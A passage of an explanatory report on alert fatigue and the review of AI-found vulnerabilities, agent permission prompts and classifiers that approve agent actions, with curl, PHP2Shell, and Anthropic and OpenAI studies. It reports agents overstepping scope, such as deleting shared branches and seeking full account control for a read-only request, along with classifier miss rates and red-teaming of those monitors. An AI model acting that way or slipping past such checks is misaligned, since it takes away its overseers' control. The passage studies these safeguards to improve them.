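The precision is 91% if every real fault counts as a true finding, and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. The reproducers help to explain the higher figure. The lower figure depends on judgements about users and attackers, and Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but that far too many faults were labelled vulnerabilities. curl had also recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, so the lower figure would have been somewhat higher a few months earlier.

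Checking the batch at three hours a report would have taken 135 hours. A specialist at Anthropic could have saved much of that time by reporting most of the findings as ordinary bugs, which can wait. The maintainers wanted to hear about the bugs. They had asked to join the scheme, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote.

The same scanner had already produced a far more useful report. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to report curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, with a complete set-up for reproducing it. The maintainers confirmed the vulnerability within hours and released a fix on 14 October, two weeks before their next version was due. They still thought a successful attack unlikely, because many conditions had to hold at once. Comparing one selected finding with a whole batch isn't quite fair, although selecting findings is a reviewer's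 job.

Other developers also involve people before AI findings reach maintainers. Google has had an expert check the findings of Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding flaws, before reporting them. The security company Aisle has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl so far, more than anyone else, and Stenberg credits the skilled people who back up its software.

None of this measures sensitivity, because there is no complete list of software flaws to check against, as there is for sizeable earthquakes. For its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ended in 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA planted flaws in real programs for AI systems to find and repair. The organisers could then count the planted flaws that the systems missed, though these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

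Without such a test, a short list of findings is easy to misread. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model, known for its skill at finding flaws, found one low-impact vulnerability in curl, according to anderegg.ca's *On curl and Mythos* (2026). The October release alone repaired 22 flaws, so the single finding did not mean that curl had few left.

### Should a person check before sending?

PHP's security team accepts reports from people who used AI to find the flaw or write the report. The sender must reproduce the fault on a real copy of PHP, check it against the team's published policy on what counts as a vulnerability, and understand what they are sending. Daubois says this is because ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real one.

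Between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. That suggests a precision of about 12%, although one CVE can result from several reports and the figures exclude reports still awaiting a decision. The team also uses AI to test reports and group those with the same cause, but a person judges every report, and no reporter gets a reply until someone has tried to reproduce the fault.

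The objection to requiring human review is that attackers have similar tools, and may find and exploit a flaw while a true report of it waits for review. Stenberg disagrees with people who tell him to ignore AI reports, because a real vulnerability is dangerous even if an AI found it.

Software can do some of the checking. Before a report reaches anyone, it could run the reproducer on a standard copy of the program and reject the report if nothing happens. That takes minutes and would stop many of the reports that Daubois complains about. It would not have helped much with the 45 findings sent to curl, because nearly all of those faults were real and the difficulty was deciding which ones mattered. The sender needs someone who knows the program to make that decision, and the question is how much of that person's time it would take.

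### PHP in October 2026

A severe case that autumn involved two related PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server. The dates come mainly from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying fault |
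| 24 August and 18 September | Wiz, another security firm, and then OpenAI report further ways to attack it |
| 20 October | Details leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases the repairs, a day earlier than planned |
| 19 November | PHP repairs seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete October repair |

The two reports on 11 August are good evidence for the objection. Two teams independently found the same fault and reported it on the same day, so an attacker could also have found it that summer.

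But checking the finding took little of the total time. Calif needed 12 days to start its audit, find the fault and build a working demonstration, and everyone on PHP's security team agreed that the problem was real once they saw it. The repair took another 71 days. Even if Calif could have saved a week by reporting its first suspicion unchecked, PHP's users would have received the repair at most one week sooner out of about 12 weeks, and only if the maintainers had believed the report.

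A developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody could show how an attacker would use it, every possible fix had drawbacks, and the team kept postponing the work. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". The flaw became the top priority as soon as Calif sent a demonstration.

This supports the maintainers' demand for evidence, but a project that closes every report lacking a demonstrated attack will sometimes dismiss a real flaw. The suspicion in 2024 was correct, and the flaw remained for two years partly because no one had demonstrated an attack.

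Most of the 71 days went on work that faster reporting could not shorten. The faulty pattern could appear in many places, and Dusch said missing even one would be a problem. PHP also distributes source code, so the patch had to pass through Debian, Red Hat and other organisations that package it for users. The team gave them the patch early under an embargo (an agreement to publish nothing before a set time). It also worked with firms such as Cloudflare, which could block attacks on sites that had not yet updated.

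Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif published a video of its demonstration by mistake and that copies kept circulating after it was deleted. The leak made the timing of the repair more urgent. Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, then released the repair more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. The early release protected Chainguard's customers but put other people at greater risk. The foundation complained that attackers could study Chainguard's repaired version to find the flaw while everyone else was still waiting for the patch.

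Sources differ on when attacks began. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches were released. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which draws on decoy servers that record attacks, puts the earliest related activity on the morning of the release. The foundation tested several supposed attacks that were circulating the evening before the release and found none that worked.

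By 28 October GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts and two successes, both that day and from the same address. Other attackers did more damage. On the same day, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls. Attackers therefore used the flaws within about a week of the release, while PHP's maintainers had needed ten weeks to repair them. On these figures, the best way to stay ahead of attackers is to repair flaws faster and get the repairs to users sooner. If AI systems eventually write and test reliable repairs within a day, a week of human review before submission will be much harder to justify.

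Haste also caused problems. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November release had to finish a repair left incomplete in October. Another flaw became public two days after the October release and remained unpatched for about four weeks, although users could protect themselves by turning off one setting.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The low number of confirmed break-ins doesn't answer this, because the flaws may have been hard to exploit, or the closures, blocks and quick updates may have prevented attacks. Similarly, a police visit may prevent the violence that would have proved a warning right.

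Many servers will not get the repair. Of 5.1 million internet addresses that one analysis identified as running PHP, at least 758,000 used versions that the project no longer updates. The alert was correct for their owners too, but the patch that came with it didn't fit the version they were running.

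## AI agents that ask for approval

Someone working with an AI agent may get a hundred alerts in a day, and the agent stops work until they answer each one. They have far less time for each alert than PHP's maintainers, who could spend weeks on a single report.

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents ask the user for consent before a risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a strict version of this, in which the company's programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

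When an agent pauses for approval, the pause is an alert that a set of rules or a classifier has flagged the next step as possibly harmful. The user can override the agent by refusing. If the user doesn't answer, the agent does nothing, so not answering is much safer than it was under Robodebt. But an agent that asks for approval at 6 p.m. may still be waiting at 9 the next morning.

Most of the flagged steps are harmless, such as fetching a web page or running a short script, but the dangerous ones can look just as ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete versions on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

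### What a 97% approval rate shows

That article reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026. The company sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, which is alert fatigue among people who must approve an agent's steps.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are approving steps without reviewing them, just as a high override rate doesn't prove that people are ignoring alerts. If 97% of the steps are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them.

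Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task. People evidently do say no when asked about something they care about. But a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point, so the two rates measure different things.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy people. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had set a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. This is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and it removes the alerts for dangerous steps along with the rest.

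The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing harmful. The company also gave the same commands to the classifier it has built to allow or block an agent's steps.

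| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers did worse on the commands the classifier missed, refusing only 5% of them, so using both would have caught only six more commands than the classifier alone.

The participants had no files of their own at risk, so they probably took less care than they would at work. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic, which sells the classifier, also had an interest in the result. Even so, the catch rate for clearly dangerous commands was only 13.6%, so low that human review would still look weak after a large allowance for the artificial setting.

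Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with fatigue, but it may also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those where the classifier decided. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

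### Why more checking can catch less

If attention declines with each prompt, an agent that asks more often may be less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model. A guard gives every action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity K, and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at review number n is

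r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − K)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 50 therefore catches everything up to the 50th review, 80% at the 60th, and 20% from the 90th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous and spread evenly through the reviewer's day, and the guard is fairly good at ranking the actions. The numbers of dangerous actions in the second column are invented.

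| Actions escalated per day | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 50 | 7 | 100% | 7.0 |
| 75 | 8 | 91% | 7.3 |
| 100 | 9 | 76% | 6.8 |
| 200 | 10 | 48% | 4.8 |
| 500 | 10 | 31% | 3.1 |

Escalating 100 actions instead of 75 shows the reviewer one more dangerous action, but lowers the average chance of catching each dangerous action by about a sixth. A reviewer who receives all 500 actions catches fewer dangerous ones than a reviewer who receives 25.

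The decline depends on the order in which the reviewer handles requests. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, extra escalations would never reduce the total, because the reviews done while tired would all come at the end. The public-health reviewers can work that way because they have a ranked list, but an agent's requests arrive one at a time, and each one holds up the task.

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, labelling 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model supplied the risk scores. The penalty was 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked and 1 point for escalating a safe one. With a reviewer who never tired, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty, as the C/(C + L) rule would lead us to expect when a miss is penalised so much more than a false alert. This was no longer the best policy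 once reviewer fatigue was included.

| Reviewer's capacity K | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The percentages don't apply to ordinary work. Turan chose hard cases, and two thirds of them count as dangerous, so a guard that escalates only a third of the actions must miss many dangerous ones. Where dangerous actions are rare, the best share to escalate could be much lower, as in the invented example, where it is 15%.

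There is also no agreed list of dangerous actions to measure against. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers, each labeling the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The main limitation is that Turan simulated reviewer fatigue and did not study real reviewers. As Turan says, the rise and fall in safety follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The size of the effect also depends on that curve. If attention in the worked example fell 40 times more slowly, the best policy in the table would catch 9.7 dangerous actions a day and escalating everything would catch 9.0, a small difference. The hospital studies differ on how much frequent alarms slow nurses down, which is a reason for caution here.

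Anthropic's planted commands allow a rough check. If people catch 17% of dangerous actions in their first 50 reviews and 5% after that, the best result in the worked example is 1.2 catches a day, at 50 escalations. Escalating everything gives 0.6. Catches still rise and then fall as escalations increase, but they stay very low throughout. Turan's model starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands before they had much time to get tired. On those figures, asking less often helps somewhat, but getting people to read the prompts at all is the larger problem.

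### Screening alerts in security centres

Computer-security teams have been trying for years to have software do the first round of checking. Many large organisations have a security operations centre, where analysts watch for intruders. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites an industry survey in which these teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them.

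Very few of these alerts are about real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one large centre only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The paper surveys software that discards alerts, ranks them, groups those from the same incident, or summarises them for an analyst. Discarding alerts saves the most work but is also the riskiest, since a missed attack can be far more damaging than the loss of an analyst's time. Designers therefore usually limit the share of true alerts the filter may discard, typically to under 2%, and then remove as many other alerts as they can.

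Suppose a centre gets 100,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are true, and its analysts can review 5,000 (the volumes are invented). If they pick at random, they see a true alert about every other day. A filter that discards 95% of all alerts but only 2% of the true ones leaves them 5,000 alerts a day, 9.8 of them true on average. It discards one true alert every five days without an analyst seeing it.

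This looks like an excellent trade-off, provided the 2% is right. Ndichu and colleagues found that only 9 of the 87 main studies in their survey used real alert data from working centres or an actual deployment. Just one tested its method in more than one environment. A filter trained on one company's data may do much worse at another, and the analysts there would have trouble noticing.

An alert that an analyst doesn't get to stays in the queue, where a colleague may find it, and the analyst knows it hasn't been checked. A filter that hides alerts can leave analysts with a short list and the impression that they have checked everything.

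The best-documented large deployment, described in *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026), screens warnings of technical failures, not intrusions. It is at a large internet company, called Company-X in the paper, where engineers were getting about 300,000 alerts a day from one gaming platform. Some alerts sounded constantly because somebody had set a threshold too low. Others came every night when a computer restarted on schedule.

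To find this noise, the designers added an imaginary alert to the data that goes off every minute. A model then learns which real alerts tend to occur alongside it. The system discards those that nearly always do, since they are probably noise. This cut the 300,000 alerts to about 15,000 a day. A language model then reviews each minute's remaining alerts and either writes a summary with a suggested repair or, if it judges that no action is needed, sends the engineers nothing.

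At one company, the average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21. This is a before-and-after comparison, but the change is large, and the part of the system that discards alerts had been running for more than a year.

It is less clear how many important alerts the system discards. Yu and colleagues report a score of 0.92 that combines precision with the share of critical alerts kept, so the system could have lost anywhere from none to about 15% of the critical alerts. They also identified critical alerts from engineers' incident reports, so a failure that nobody reported would not count as a miss. A real fault that had set off an alert every minute for weeks would also look much like noise.

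Software can do more than raise or discard an alert. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes an experimental system that searches the logs around an alert and returns one of four verdicts: malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. A centre could discard only the alerts judged benign and send the uncertain ones to an analyst, together with the evidence the software has collected.

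### Letting software approve the agent's steps

Agent developers now use the same approach. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have by default let a classifier decide whether to allow risky steps instead of asking the user. When the classifier blocks a step, the agent gets the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue.

Anthropic built the classifier in two stages. The first makes a fast yes-or-no decision about whether to block an action, and errs towards blocking. The second is slower and rechecks only the actions the first one flagged. On real work by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

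If an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous (an invented figure), the second stage avoids about 810 unnecessary blocks but lets through one more dangerous action. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the dangerous action is. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit a project's files but do little else. It needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that gives or refuses this approval. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions from within the company, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused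 seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user had three prompts to answer instead of 720.

Both companies have published error rates in each direction.

| Test | Harmless or approved actions stopped | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real work by its staff | 0.4% | 17% |
| Anthropic, invented attempts to send data outside | | 5.7% |
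| Anthropic, commands planted among testers' prompts | | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, real requests by OpenAI's staff | 0.9% | |
| Trębacz and colleagues, invented cases of an agent going too far | | 9.7% |

The table can't show which company's classifier is better, because each was tested on different cases. The 17% comes from 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. For OpenAI's 0.9%, the researchers compared the reviewing agent's decisions with requests that users had approved. Since users approve nearly everything, some of the agent's refusals may have been correct.

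Whether the classifier improves safety depends on what it replaces. Its miss rates look high for a safety device, but catching 83% of dangerous actions is a great improvement for someone who has switched off all prompts. Anthropic concedes that it may be less safe for someone who really does read every prompt, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The test with planted commands doesn't contradict this advice, because the people in it were answering a long run of mostly trivial prompts. A person who gets three serious questions in a day may do far better, though nobody has published a test of that.

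Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system offers no guarantees and that testers found cases in which it approved steps it should have refused. Anthropic gave its classifier to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which tried to find dangerous actions that the classifier would allow. After Anthropic made changes, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's cases fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those cases were new to Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples. Because Apollo designed its cases to be difficult, the miss rate in normal use may differ.

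### Checking what the software discarded

When software decides which alerts a person sees, someone has to check the ones it withholds. Conklin and colleagues propose a system with such checks for sailors who monitor a submarine's computer network alongside other duties. The system would handle more alerts by itself when the sailor was busy, but it would record every alert and regularly send a sample for human review. They have not yet tested it.

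Random audits are a weak check on discarded alerts. The security centre in the example above discards about 95,000 alerts a day, including one true alert every five days. An analyst who audited 500 of them a day at random would find a true one about once every two and a half years. Even if the filter broke and started to discard half of the true alerts, the audit would typically take more than a month to find one. The audit would work better if it concentrated on alerts that the filter only just discarded and on kinds of alert that the filter had not handled before.

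Audits work better for agents than for intrusion detection if dangerous actions are more common than real intrusions. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous and 17% of those are missed, someone who checks 500 approved actions a day would find a dangerous one about every 12 days.

Planted test cases give an answer much sooner. If the security centre added 20 imitation attacks to its alerts every day, it could discover on the first day that a filter was discarding half of them. The same method can test people, as Anthropic's study did, so long as approving the planted step does no harm. An organisation could do this continuously to check whether its reviewers were still reading the requests. Planted cases can cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, so a centre needs some random audits as well.

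Records of human decisions are unreliable training data. Turan suggests a guard could learn from the actions its reviewer always approves. But if that reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the guard will learn to approve dangerous actions too. Ndichu and colleagues raise a similar concern about security filters that learn from tired analysts. If an analyst wrongly dismisses a true alert, the filter may learn to discard similar ones.

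### Limiting the damage

Some mistakes matter less because the user can undo them. Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a check by the classifier, since programmers normally keep earlier versions and can restore them. But Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so users who want to do that have to do it themselves.

Restricting what an agent can access is more dependable than judging each step it takes. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the account. A classifier blocked the attempt, but the classifier would have been unnecessary if the agent had lacked the power to assign that role. OpenAI keeps Codex within technical boundaries, requires explicit approval for higher-risk steps and logs the agent's actions. OpenAI's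 *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two controls on the company's always-on agents, called dots: rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts.

Users also need to be able to stop an agent mid-task. When OpenAI released an agent that could operate a web browser, it promised that users could "interrupt, take over the browser, or stop tasks at any point", according to News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*. The stop control should act on the program that runs the agent, so that it works whatever the agent is doing.

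A stop button helps only if someone knows when to press it. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds will have taken 360 steps if a person first checks on it after an hour, and some companies leave agents running overnight. Software therefore has to be able to stop the agent too. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier has blocked three steps in a row, or 20 in one session. That alert is worth reading because the agent has repeatedly tried to take steps that the classifier flagged as dangerous.

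Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Messages it has sent aren't recalled, and a job may be left half finished, for example with some customer records in a new format and the rest in the old one. The user then needs a log of the completed steps and a copy of the data saved before the task began. The agent should ask before taking any step that restoring a copy can't undo, even if it may do everything else without asking.
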